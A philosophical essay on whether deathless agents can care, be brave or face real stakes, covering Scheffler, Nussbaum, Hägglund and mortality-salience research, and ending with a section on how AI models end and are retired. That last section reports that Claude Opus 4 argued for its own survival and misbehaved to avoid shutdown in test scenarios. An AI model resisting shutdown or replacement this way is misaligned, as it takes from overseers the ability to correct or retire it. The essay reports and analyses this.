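Suppose a deathless woman can open a clinic in any year n, and opening it then is worth n/(n+1). Each year is better than the one before, so she has no best option. A deadline would help her. If she knew she had ten years, she would open the clinic in the tenth, which is worth 10/11. This is probably the best case for the view that agents need deadlines. But she can still tell a good plan from a bad one without a deadline. Opening in year 99 is worth 0.99, and no later date could add more than 0.01. She needs to pick a date that is good enough and keep to it. If she insisted on the best date, she could never choose one, but that would be a fault in her rule for choosing and wouldn't show that the clinic had stopped mattering to her.

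A risk of death also gives the carer a best year to open the clinic. If she has a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, including the first, the expected value of opening in a given year is that year's payoff multiplied by her chance of living to collect it. This is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 for the first year, 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54 for the second, 0.729 × 3/4, or about 0.547, for the third, and about 0.525 for the fourth, so she should open the clinic in year 3.

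She should wait as long as (*n* + 1)² is smaller than 1 divided by the yearly risk. With a risk of 1 in 10, she should act in year 3, the first year in which *n* + 1 exceeds the square root of 10 (about 3.16). The ageless being with a risk of 1 in 2,000 should act in year 44. So in a case like this, even a remote danger of death gives her a reason not to postpone forever, even if she lives much longer than an ordinary person and doesn't know when she will die.

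### Discounting and danger

The same numbers come out if nobody in the story can die. A deathless carer who discounts by 0.9 a year gives the clinic in year *n* a weight of 0.9ⁿ × *n*/(*n* + 1), and she also opens it in year 3. (This counts the first year at 0.9, whereas the three projects above got full weight in the first year, but that difference scales every option alike and changes no decision.)

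Let *s* be an agent's chance of surviving each year and *d* its discount factor. A reward *v* in year *n* is then worth *s*ⁿ × *d*ⁿ × *v*, or (*sd*)ⁿ × *v*, so agents with the same product *sd* make the same choices. For example, an agent with a survival chance of 0.9 and no impatience will choose as a deathless agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does, and so will an agent with a survival chance of 0.95 and a discount factor of about 0.947. This holds whatever the rewards are and whenever they come, provided that the yearly risk of death is constant, the agent can't change it, and it places no value on anything after its death.

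A deathless agent that discounts future rewards can hurry and set priorities exactly as a mortal does. If mortality matters only because it makes people rank their projects, discounting has the same effect, and a program's designers could build it in by setting a single number, the discount rate.

The two agents hurry for different reasons. The mortal carer opens her clinic in year 3 because she may not be alive in year 4, while the discounting carer does so because year 4 matters less to her. If a doctor convinced both that they were in no danger, only the mortal carer would start to wait. She would also give something up to be safer, since halving her yearly risk of death to 1 in 20 would raise the value of her best plan from about 0.547 to about 0.652. The discounting carer faces no such risk, so she would gain nothing from added safety.

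The two carers differ most clearly in how they treat people they will never meet. Suppose that training a successor today will save a patient fifty years from now, whether or not the carer is still alive. If the mortal carer cares about the patient and not just about her own part in saving him, she can give his life full weight, just as people make wills to benefit those who outlive them. The discounting carer gives it a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent, so she would let 190 patients die in fifty years' time to save one now. The two carers matched only on the assumption that nothing after death counted, and without that assumption the mortal can be more patient than the immortal.

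Even two agents who made the same choices in every possible situation might not care alike. On Scheffler's account, valuing something normally involves being prone to feel emotions about it, as well as treating facts about it as reasons. An agent that made the same choices as the carer but felt nothing when a patient died would lack part of what valuing normally involves. But that part doesn't seem to depend on how much time an agent has. The carer who can never die and who grieves for the patient she didn't reach believes that his life was valuable, feels that her grief is deserved, and will treat the next alarm as a reason to drive. She meets all of Scheffler's conditions even though her time is unlimited.

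## Danger, loss and choices that cannot be undone

A deathless agent can still be hurt and can still lose things permanently. Scheffler thinks the prospect of death gives people their ideas of danger and safety and their reasons to set priorities. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum once argued that courage and generosity also depend on that prospect, and Hägglund holds that people can care only about what they might lose. On these arguments, a choice has stakes because the agent could lose something, so whether a deathless agent's choices can have stakes depends on which possible losses the arguments require.

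### Stages, illness and danger

People grow up, mature and decline, and Scheffler observes that each stage has its own tasks and rewards. Saying a first word is an achievement for a baby but not for her father. Scheffler thinks achievements like this depend on the stage they belong to, and that our idea of a life essentially includes a beginning, a middle and an end. In his IEET essay, Danaher finds this less persuasive than Scheffler's other reasons, since an endless life could also have stages of limited length, though it might be harder to attach particular achievements to them. A baby's first word is an achievement because she couldn't speak before, and learning Finnish at 400 would be an achievement for the same reason. Ferrero adds that we can easily imagine staying mature for ever, and want to, so the fact that people decline gives them no reason to welcome decline.

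Scheffler says that our ideas of loss, illness, injury, harm, risk and danger get much of their content from our knowledge that we can die at any moment and certainly will in the end. Without these ideas, he thinks, it would be unclear what anyone meant by health or safety.

People call migraine an illness, and dread the dentist, without any thought of dying. Ferrero observes that some losses are like pain in that they don't depend on how long a life lasts. Disappointment is a loss even if the person later gets what she wanted, and so is the loss of standing that comes from betrayal, neglect or discrimination. A woman whose colleagues shut her out for a year has lost something, even if they later take her back. Scheffler claims only that death supplies "much" of the content of concepts like illness and loss, and he is right that a broken hip frightens an 85-year-old partly because it may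 kill her. If it could never kill her, she would have less to fear, but she would still have months of pain and might not walk again.

Danaher remarks that a being who could not die would presumably also be free of hunger and thirst. If it were free of pain and injury too, it would have little use for the idea of danger to itself. But being unable to suffer harm is a much stronger condition than being unable to die. Tithonus, for example, could not die but withered for ever.

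### Courage among the gods

In "Mortal Immortals", a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Nussbaum drew on Lucretius's comparison of life to a banquet, which has a natural end. She argued that human values belong to lives with a limited span, and that removing the limits would destroy those values instead of making them last.

Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, sets out Nussbaum's argument that courage involves acting "in the face of death", so Homer's gods cannot have it, at least in the form we know. In her view, moderation means controlling appetites that can make a person ill and eventually kill her, and justice and generosity concern sharing food and other things that people need to live. If children didn't need their parents to survive, or citizens their city, human relationships would take on the "optional, playful character" that Homer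 gives to relationships among the gods.

Nussbaum also suggested that a friendship lacks some depth if one friend cannot sacrifice herself for the other. *Nussbaum: Immortal Mortals* (2009), a blog post about the chapter, objects that a woman may be ready to die for her friend but never have occasion to, and that her love is worth no less. Nussbaum could answer that a goddess could not die for her friend even if the occasion arose. A goddess can still sacrifice other things for her friend, though.

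Some of the *Iliad* supports Nussbaum. Apollo declines to fight Poseidon over mortals, who flourish for a while like leaves and then wither. But the poem's gods also feel pain, and they can bear it well or badly. When Aphrodite is carrying her injured son Aeneas off the battlefield, the Greek warrior Diomedes stabs her in the wrist. She screams, drops her son and flees to her mother on Olympus. An immortal goddess could still have been brave enough to hold on to him.

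Another Greek god, Prometheus, is braver. He steals fire for human beings, and Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver every day and it grows back every night. In *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, he says he knew he would suffer for helping mortals but had not expected to suffer so much. His immortality makes the sacrifice larger, because death cannot end the punishment.

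Fischer argues that immortal people could still show courage in the face of horrible pain, disfigurement, separation from loved ones or financial ruin. Parents would still have to protect immortal children from injury, and people guaranteed to survive could still need a fair share of resources to live decently. A failed marriage would still hurt, and the pain could last indefinitely. The couple might hope to reconcile some day, but they would have to weigh that hope against the prospect of long suffering and many failures.

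He also considers a philosopher with unlimited time to submit papers to a leading journal. An acceptance could still mean something to her, because getting in would be at least as hard as it is now, rejections could pile up without limit, and somebody at a conference might ask how she had lived so long and published only one paper.

Fischer doesn't claim that immortality would change nothing. Achilles goes back into battle knowing that he will die young if he does, and no immortal could do that. Nussbaum wrote that endless life would end "value as we know it", so the dispute is partly about how much a value can change and still be the same one. Her earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) allowed for a wider idea of courage. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she says courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage", and Prometheus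 risks the second.

### What Nussbaum took back

Nussbaum later changed her mind. Ferrero finds a recantation in her work of 1999, the year she replied to Fischer, and another in her essay "The Damage of Death" (2013). According to Soifer's (2017) review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, the essay criticizes "a younger Martha". It also rejects Williams's claim that endless life would necessarily be tedious. Nussbaum now holds that most deaths are bad for the people who die because they "interrupt their cherished projects" (quoted in another review of the same book). That reviewer complains that she has no answer to Epicurus, who would ask how an interruption can be bad for someone who no longer exists. She might be able to use Williams's answer, which starts from what the person wants while she is alive.

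She still worries that a person might live on while everyone around her aged, or that the rich might live for ever by making use of the poor. If everybody lived for ever, the world might become insupportable, and relations between generations, including having and raising children, might suffer. These worries mostly concern justice and how people would live together, and they do not imply that an immortal could not be brave or generous. The first worry even assumes that the survivor could grieve for her friends.

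Papademas (2026) defends the older view in *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy*, arguing that sacrifice, legacy and concern for later generations rest on mortality. He imagines a society in which people live for ever and no new people are born, and says that its members would need to find new reasons to care about anything beyond their own existence. He may be right about that society, but the argument has less bearing on a single immortal living among people who go on being born and dying.

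### Caring for what can be lost

Hägglund's *This Life* (2019) argues that caring about something involves believing both that it is worth keeping and that one could lose it. Someone who thought it perfectly safe would have no reason to look after it or be anxious about it. His opening example is the coast of northern Sweden, where he returns each summer. The landscape moves him partly because he may never see it again, and he cares about preserving it because he knows that nothing guarantees it will last. He calls this attitude secular faith, meaning devotion to lives that will end and to projects that can fail.

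Hägglund directs this argument at religious hopes for eternity. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis wrote *A Grief Observed* after his wife died, and Hägglund points out that Lewis wanted her and their shared life back. Eternal rest in God could not give him that, because a husband and wife would have nothing to do for each other in a state that nothing can disturb. Hägglund concludes that eternal life is undesirable as well as unattainable.

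But suppose that a mother learns that her daughter has become indestructible. She would surely be relieved, and it would be strange if she stopped caring about her daughter just when she got what she most wanted for her. Hägglund can reply that the daughter might still be unhappy, or stop speaking to her, so the mother still has something to lose. This is a good reply, but it implies that a relationship can be at stake even between two people who will never die.

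Religious readers can also deny that caring requires danger. Many Christians believe that God loves the world although he cannot be harmed. *And All Shall Be Changed*, an essay on virtue in the world to come, argues that the virtues are primarily dispositions people need to enjoy perfect conditions, and only secondarily a means of improving a broken world. Temperance, for example, would let people enjoy their pleasures forever, and courage would let them enjoy the full bodily presence of God. This is probably not what most people mean by courage, since nothing bad could happen to people in such a world. The claim about temperance is more convincing, because even someone in no danger can spoil a pleasure by overdoing it.

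Hägglund uses "finite" to mean both that people depend on others and that they live in relation to death. A being could depend on others for everything that makes its life worth living and still be unable to die.

### Mortality, fragility and irreversibility

These arguments do not distinguish between three conditions that usually occur together in human life. An agent is mortal if its own life can end. The things it cares about are fragile if they can die, break or fade. Its actions are irreversible if no one can later undo them. When a man's wife dies because he drove carelessly, he has lost someone fragile through an act he cannot undo, and the accident probably reminds him that he will die too.

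Each condition can occur without the others. A mathematician who will die at 70 may care most about prime numbers, which nobody can destroy. A gardener who loses her beans to a late frost may sow another row the next week, so the beans are fragile but the loss of a crop is not final. Two immortal friends can do something irreversible even if their friendship is perfectly secure. If one gives away the other's secret, she may be forgiven, but she cannot make it a secret again.

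Scheffler's best-known thought experiment depends on humanity's fragility. As Papademas recounts it, Scheffler asks us to imagine that humanity will perish shortly after our own deaths. He thinks that many pursuits, such as scientific research and social improvement, would then lose their appeal. The scenario changes the fate of other people but not the length of our own lives. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler concludes that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people's survival after our deaths than on our own. He also thinks we need to die to keep that confidence, but the thought experiment does not support this claim.

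### The carer who cannot die

Suppose a carer is indestructible and knows it, but her patients are mortal. She is parked between two patients' houses when both their alarms go off. The woman to the east is having an asthma attack, and the man to the west has a failing heart. The carer drives east, and the man dies before she can leave the woman.

His life was fragile and her choice was irreversible, and neither fact depends on her own mortality. She may have a million years to save other people, but she will never have another chance to save him. Her choice is therefore as final as it would be for a mortal colleague who made the same one.

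The carer can still have most of the virtues that Nussbaum discussed. She needs justice to decide which house to go to, because she should consider who has the better chance and whom she has promised to help, and ignore which family gives her gifts. She needs moderation because a patient could die if she is drunk when the alarm goes, even though drinking cannot kill her. She can also show courage, because if her car goes through the ice on a lake, she may spend hours conscious in freezing water before somebody pulls her out. It may take more courage to visit the dead man's daughter the next day and explain why she went to the other house.

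She can also feel grief and regret. Ferrero points out that such regret need not involve blame, since a person can choose correctly and still mourn what she had to sacrifice. If she had told the man she would always come when he pressed his button, she has also broken his trust, which is a separate loss. The district may trust her again after some years of reliable work, but she can never apologise to him. A mortal carer would be in the same position, but would not have to live with it for as long.

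The indestructible carer cannot risk or give up her life for a patient. She cannot truthfully tell a frightened man that she too will die one day. She can give away a house or a practice, but she cannot bequeath one. Some of her generosity also involves less sacrifice. If she doesn't need food, she gives up only a pleasure when she hands a hungry patient her dinner.

An indestructible carer has fewer excuses than a mortal one. A mortal who decides not to go into a burning house may have no reason to reproach herself. The indestructible carer would still be burned, perhaps badly, but she can't say that she would have died. She deserves less admiration than a mortal for going in, and she will find it harder to justify staying outside. Her choice still matters at least as much as the mortal's.

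### Whether every loss passes

A defender of mortality can accept all of this and still say that the carer ultimately has nothing to lose. She will outlive every patient, friend and colleague, and she will outlast her grief for each of them. A mortal who loses what she lives for may not have enough years left to recover, so she has to take the loss seriously. Apollo does not have to, and his remark about leaves sounds like that of someone who has seen a great many people die and expects to see many more.

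This is the best remaining argument that the carer's own mortality is necessary, but "passing" could refer to the carer's pain or to the loss itself. The pain may pass even though the dead man stays dead. Fischer gives an example that helps to separate the two, though he uses it for a different purpose. A woman dies while trekking in the Himalayas, and five minutes later her father, at home in the United States, dies of a heart attack without having heard. Fischer thinks that something bad happened to the father in those five minutes, although he felt nothing and could not have learned of her death. If he is right, a loss is distinct from the pain it causes and can continue after the pain ends.

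Ordinary people also outlive much of what they care about. Someone who gets a puppy at 30 expects to outlive it, and probably several dogs after it. A nurse of 25 on a ward for the very old will outlive nearly all her patients. Many people in these positions still take the deaths seriously, so expecting to survive a loss is not enough to make it trivial.

The carer's total grief need not fade to nothing, even if her grief for each patient does. Suppose that two of her patients die every winter, and that her grief for each one halves every year. After some years, her total grief will be about four times that of a single fresh loss at the end of each winter, and will fall to about twice by the start of the next, for as long as she keeps the job. She might instead grow numb after 10,000 years and 20,000 deaths, but that is a prediction about how minds wear out, and a mortal who worked through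 an epidemic could grow numb in the same way.

The *Iliad* also shows an immortal responding differently from Apollo. The sea goddess Thetis mourns for her mortal son, Achilles, before he is dead, and Zeus says that she cannot forget her grief. She could presumably treat his life as too brief to matter, since he will be dead for nearly all of hers, but she doesn't. Her attitude makes sense to readers, although the poem is not evidence about real immortals, and someone who thinks that only mortals can care has to explain why it shouldn't.

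The carer might also put off becoming more conscientious until the next century, as she might put off opening her clinic. Her improvement would help the people who needed her then, but not those she had already neglected.

The argument works better against an agent that cares only about things as safe as itself. If the carer's patients were indestructible too, never suffered for long, and someone could reverse anything she did to them, it would matter much less which way she turned at the junction. If she had promised to go west, turning east would still break that promise, but her patients could reasonably tell her not to worry about it.

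## What experiments with people show about limited time

Scheffler's claim that scarce time pushes people to form values is partly psychological, and so is the popular idea that remembering death makes people take life seriously. Psychologists can't study immortal people, but since the late 1980s they have reminded people of death, or changed how much time people think they have left, and recorded how those people's behavior changed.

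### Half an hour of free time

Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford, developed socioemotional selectivity theory to explain why many people grow happier with age despite worse health. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), an early statement of the theory, people's social goals concern either learning things or managing emotions. People who see their time as open-ended put learning first, so they seek out new acquaintances, while those who see it as short prefer people they are already close to. On this theory, age matters because older people usually have less time left.

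In the standard test, people imagine they have a free half hour and choose someone to spend it with. The options are a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seem to have much in common with, and the author of a book they have read. Older people mostly choose the relative, while younger people split about evenly among the three. But if younger people first imagine that they will soon move away, they mostly choose the relative too.

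Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, also asked older people in the United States and Hong Kong to imagine having more time left. In one version, their doctor calls about a medical advance that will almost certainly let them live far longer than they expected. The participants' preference for familiar company disappeared.

In a related experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address*, younger and older people preferred different advertisements from the same pairs. The age differences disappeared when participants imagined that a medical advance would give them 20 more years of life.

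Spending a few minutes imagining 20 extra years of life was enough to shift preferences that people often attribute to ageing itself. But some participants may have chosen what they thought someone with that extra time ought to choose. Studies of events that really threaten people's lives avoid that problem.

### The same question in a pandemic

In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) asked four samples of American adults the half-hour question, two at the first peak of the pandemic and two after vaccines became available. They expected young people to choose like old people in 2020, when everyone's life seemed fragile, and to return to their usual preferences in 2021. The table shows the share of each age group that chose the relative.

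| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over | Gap between youngest and oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 (254 people) | 66% | 71% | 77% | 11 points |
| May 2020 (577 people) | 65% | 67% | 72% | 7 points |
| March 2021 (527 people) | 58% | 71% | 73% | 15 points |
| June 2021 (490 people) | 51% | 63% | 71% | 20 points |

The differences between age groups were statistically significant in 2021 but not in 2020. The change was clearest among the youngest adults, about two thirds of whom chose the relative in 2020 and just over half in 2021. The oldest group's choices hardly changed. Jiang and Carstensen conclude that young people's preferences in 2020 were indistinguishable from those of their elders, which slightly overstates the similarity. Across the two 2020 surveys, the gap between the youngest and the oldest averages about 9 percentage points, roughly twice its standard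 error, so a smaller age difference probably remained.

It is also unclear whether a sense of having less time left caused the change. Jiang and Carstensen had no survey from before the pandemic and did not ask people how much time they thought they had left. In May 2020, most of those who explained their choice said their family made them feel calm and protected. This fits the theory, but frightened people might want comfort however long they expect to live. The question also described the relative as someone the respondent had "not recently seen", which probably made the option more appealing during a lockdown.

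### Whether short time makes people happier

According to the theory, a short horizon also improves older people's emotional lives by directing them towards what they find meaningful. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* that several studies found no benefit from seeing one's time as limited, and that some found the reverse.

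Early in the pandemic, Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen (2022) surveyed 1,101 Americans aged 18 to 98 for *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being*. At every age, people who saw their time as more limited felt worse. Older people tended to feel better, apparently in spite of having less time. The survey can't establish cause, because illness, for example, could make people both see their time as more limited and feel worse.

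Researchers have tried to measure how much people value their time, separately from how much time they think they have left. In *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring*, Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022) found that the older people in a sample of 1,384 savored time more, and that this partly accounted for their greater well-being. The correlation between age and savoring was 0.23, so age explains only about 5 per cent of the differences between people in savoring.

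Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed the studies since 1992 and found that they most often measure "emotionally meaningful" goals as a preference for positive over negative things. But a person can prefer pleasant pictures to unpleasant ones without finding anything more significant than before.

### Pretending to leave town

Other experiments have made time in a particular place seem short. For *Looking to the Future to Appreciate the Present* (2008), the psychologist Jaime Kurtz recruited students about six weeks before they graduated. She told some that only 1,200 hours remained and others that they still had a tenth of a year. The students given the figure in hours took part in more college activities and reported being happier, even though 1,200 hours is 50 days and a tenth of a year is only about 36.

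In *Reframing the ordinary* (2018), Layous, Kurtz and colleagues studied 139 students, most of them in their first year. Half imagined that they would move far away in 30 days, and planned the month as their last chance for a long while to enjoy the people and places they would miss. The others kept a factual record of what they did each day. After the four weeks and a two-week follow-up, well-being had risen by 0.46 standard deviations in the first group and 0.21 in the second.

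The difference of 0.25 is small, and the experiment had only a 52 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. We also can't tell whether the students were happier because of the imagined deadline or because they saw more of their friends. Layous and colleagues suggest adding a group that plans enjoyable activities without any deadline. They also mention evidence that real endings bring more mixed emotions, since people visiting a place they love for the last time feel more negative emotions as well as more positive ones.

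In *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring*, Kurtz points out that thinking about the end of a phase of life can be enough to make people savor things, even if they don't think about the end of life itself. An indestructible carer would go through many such phases. If her closest friend had a year to live, she would have as much reason to savor that year as anyone else would.

### Reminders of death

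Terror management theory gives death itself a much larger role. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed it in the 1980s. They proposed that people hold off the terror of knowing they will die by believing in a culture that gives their lives meaning and by living up to its standards. If they are right, reminding people of death should make them defend their culture's values more strongly, and deathless people might lack one of the main reasons humans are attached to their values.

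In an early experiment, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues asked 22 municipal court judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with an average of $50 for the others. In another experiment, people reminded of death recommended a larger reward for a hero who had upheld cultural values.

In the standard experiment, participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them when they die, while a control group writes about something else, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it, then rates both authors. If terror management theory is right, people reminded of death should favour the patriotic author by a wider margin. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues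 pooled 277 experiments, including many with other designs, and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology.

Klein, Cook and colleagues, in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a 1994 experiment of this kind with more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories. The team wanted to know whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed, so some laboratories used a procedure those researchers had advised on and others worked without their help. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Neither group of laboratories found the effect, so the team could not tell whether the advice helped.

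Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and argued that the effect did appear in those that had recruited enough and followed the advised procedure. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, then reran the analysis many times, varying which data they included and what they assumed beforehand about the size of the effect. Most versions gave evidence against the effect.

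*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further attempts to reproduce the effect on patriotism, one with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and one with 784 Americans online, and both failed. Some psychologists, including at least one long-standing critic of the theory, still trust the effect because their own laboratories have found it repeatedly.

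The reminders do seem to make people think about death. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that death-related thoughts came to mind more easily just after people had imagined their own death. The effect was weaker after a delay. This conflicts with the usual view among the theory's proponents that such thoughts become more accessible once people have been distracted.

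Unpublished failures could explain why the early results looked so strong. The psychology blog Replication Index notes that hardly any of the effects in a meta-analysis of these experiments are below zero. An experiment with 20 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.32, so roughly four in ten such experiments would come out below zero by chance if the true effect were 0.07, but fewer than one in a hundred would if it were 0.8. The published record therefore fits either a large effect or a small one whose failures were rarely published, and after Many Labs 4 the small effect is more likely.

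Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that values depend on death. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that the reminder led to harsher punishment only among students who already had a fairly negative view of prostitution. It strengthened their existing attitude and did not give the other students a new one. Hart (2019) also reviews rival explanations that treat death as one of a wider class of psychological threats. A deathless person could still face some of the others, such as the collapse of a way of living that Dreyfus described.

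### Horizons beyond the data

The best-supported finding is that people who see their time as short are more likely to choose familiar company. This finding concerns which option people prefer, and no experiment included a question about how much the choice mattered to them. The even spread of young people's choices doesn't show that they were indifferent, because a group can divide evenly among three options even if every member has a strong preference.

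All these studies also compare one finite horizon with another. The curve that Jiang and Carstensen fitted to their June 2021 answers gives an 80-year-old about a 79 per cent chance of choosing the relative and a 20-year-old about 48 per cent. The curve describes people between 18 and 93 and gives no information about anybody else. If we treated the difference as the effect of having 60 more years to live and extended the curve, it would predict that someone with 60 years more than the 20-year-old would choose the relative about 18 per cent of the time, and that someone with endless time never would, but we would have no reason to believe either prediction.

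The young people in these studies come closest to having an open-ended future, and outcomes clearly matter to them. One student in the control group of Layous and colleagues' experiment was told to record only facts, but she still wrote that she was "so excited" to get an A for a speech, and that she and her roommate had enjoyed watching their team win.

A defender of mortality can reply that this student knew she would die one day, and that the knowledge affected her even though she wasn't thinking about it. None of these experiments can rule that out. A direct test would need a volunteer who believed that a medical advance had made her life endless. But even that volunteer would have formed her tastes and attachments while expecting to die.

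## How AI systems end and how they persist

It is hard to say what the death of an AI system would be, so although it has no fixed lifespan, it may not be the test subject that psychologists lack. When a person dies, her body, memories and character all stop at about the same time. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which answers users by working out what text should come next, has parts that can end separately. Gershenson (2009) suggests in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* that if life is a process, death is the irreversible end of that process. This test is useful for AI systems because an operator can easily reverse most endings inside a computer.

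### Four things that could die

Training sets a model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The developer stores these weights as files. If every copy were deleted, training again would almost certainly produce different weights, so nobody could rebuild exactly the same model. Stored weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so deleting them would not stop a process, but it would prevent anyone from starting one from them again.

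Weights most resemble the ageless kind of deathless agent. The numbers don't wear out, and when a disk does, its owner can move them to another. Suppose a company keeps three copies in different cities, each with a 1 in 100 chance of destruction every year, and replaces any lost copy at New Year. If the accidents are independent, it will lose all three in the same year about once in a million years. The greater danger is that the company closes. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of closing each year and nobody takes over its files, the weights will last about a hundred years on average.

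Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that this makes models harder to keep safe, because the developer can no longer revoke access. For the same reason, the developer can no longer end the model. A widely downloaded model is about as hard to destroy as software can be, although it would still disappear if nobody kept a copy.

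An operator runs a model by loading its weights onto a group of chips, and a popular model has many copies running at once. Operators routinely stop copies, for instance when demand falls at night. Stopping a copy destroys only its unsaved data. Operators can start another copy from the same weights, and it will respond as the first would have. A running copy is therefore the clearest example of a restorable agent.

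A conversation is more like a life in some ways. It has a beginning, and early events affect later ones, since the model composes each reply from the text so far. The weights normally stay the same throughout, so whatever is particular to the conversation is in the transcript. A user can resume the conversation after a year, or copy it by rewriting an earlier message and continuing both versions, as long as somebody keeps the transcript and the weights. If the only transcript is deleted, the conversation is lost. Starting again with the same first message would probably produce a different one, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Of the four candidates, conversations end for good most often, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a death.

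A transcript can also outlast the model that helped to write it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users' existing conversations pass to newer models when the company withdraws an old one. This doesn't mean the old model survives, just as a dead man wouldn't survive because a friend took over his correspondence.

People who miss a model usually miss its character, its typical ways of responding. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, released in March 2024, as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. A model's character depends on its weights, and a developer can change it by training them further. If the developer overwrites the old weights, the program keeps running, perhaps under the same name, but the old character is lost. This fits another of Gershenson's descriptions, of death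 as the loss of a living thing's organisation. If the developer saves the old weights first, it can bring the character back.

Characters can also survive in part, because a new model may resemble an old one. *Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) argues that a new model starts from what its predecessor accumulated, while a human newborn has to start over. Of the candidates, the character is closest to what Dreyfus meant by an identity, and saved weights would protect it only as a saved copy would have protected Plenty Coups. If someone restarted Claude Opus 3 in 2050, it would respond in its old manner to people whose jokes and worries it had never encountered in training.

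Unlike Elina Makropulos, none of these candidates is free to stop permanently. A program can end its own run, but it can't prevent its operator from starting it again. If its weights were public, even its developer couldn't guarantee that it would never run again.

### What retirement ends

When a company "retires" a model, it usually withdraws access to it, often only for some users. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex for people who sign in with a subscription. But Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* notes that developers could still use the model through the API, the interface that connects their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's November list of coming API shutdowns included a preview version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, but not GPT-5.5 itself.

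GPT-4o is being retired in stages. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew the model during the release of GPT-5, then restored it because some subscribers said they needed more time to switch. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept it on the API, where it plans to shut down two versions in January 2027. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which would require OpenAI to still have the weights.

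In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it couldn't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. But it listed several harms of retiring them: users lose models they value, researchers can no longer study them, and some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Its most speculative concern was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

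Anthropic's promise to keep model weights still stood in December 2026. In *Model deprecations*, the company defines a retired model as one no longer available for use, gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, for example, so requests to that model now fail, although the promise covers its weights. Claude Opus 3 formally retired in January 2026, but Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers.

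Other developers have promised less. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed Anthropic's commitment as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's list of shutdowns includes dates and replacements but no commitment about old weights, and a user on its developer forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked the company to publish a policy. OpenAI may still keep the weights, since doing so is cheap, as Anthropic acknowledges, and companies may want them for research.

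A retired model whose weights survive resembles Beglin's immortal in a permanent coma, except that people can restart the model. By Gershenson's test it has not died, because its ending is reversible. But if nobody ever restarts it, its users and projects are no better off than if it had died.

### What models write about their own ending

Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express about how it develops and uses future models. In the first interview, a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value particular models. Claude Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace with my own retirement" but hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form to guide future models. It also wanted to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic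 gave it a blog.

Other models have seemed less calm. In fictional test scenarios described in the 2025 commitment, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values, and misbehaved to avoid shutdown when it had no ethical way to do so. Fiora Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired. One example is a passage in which Claude Opus 4 imagines "conversations like this one, and then fewer, and then none". Starlight reports that newer models are significantly less averse, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

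Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the models to be calmer, since it described the problem in 2025 as partly one of training models to relate to such situations "in more positive ways". A model could write calmly about retirement because it was content, because it had adapted, or because its developers had rewarded calm answers, and we can't determine which from the transcripts alone.

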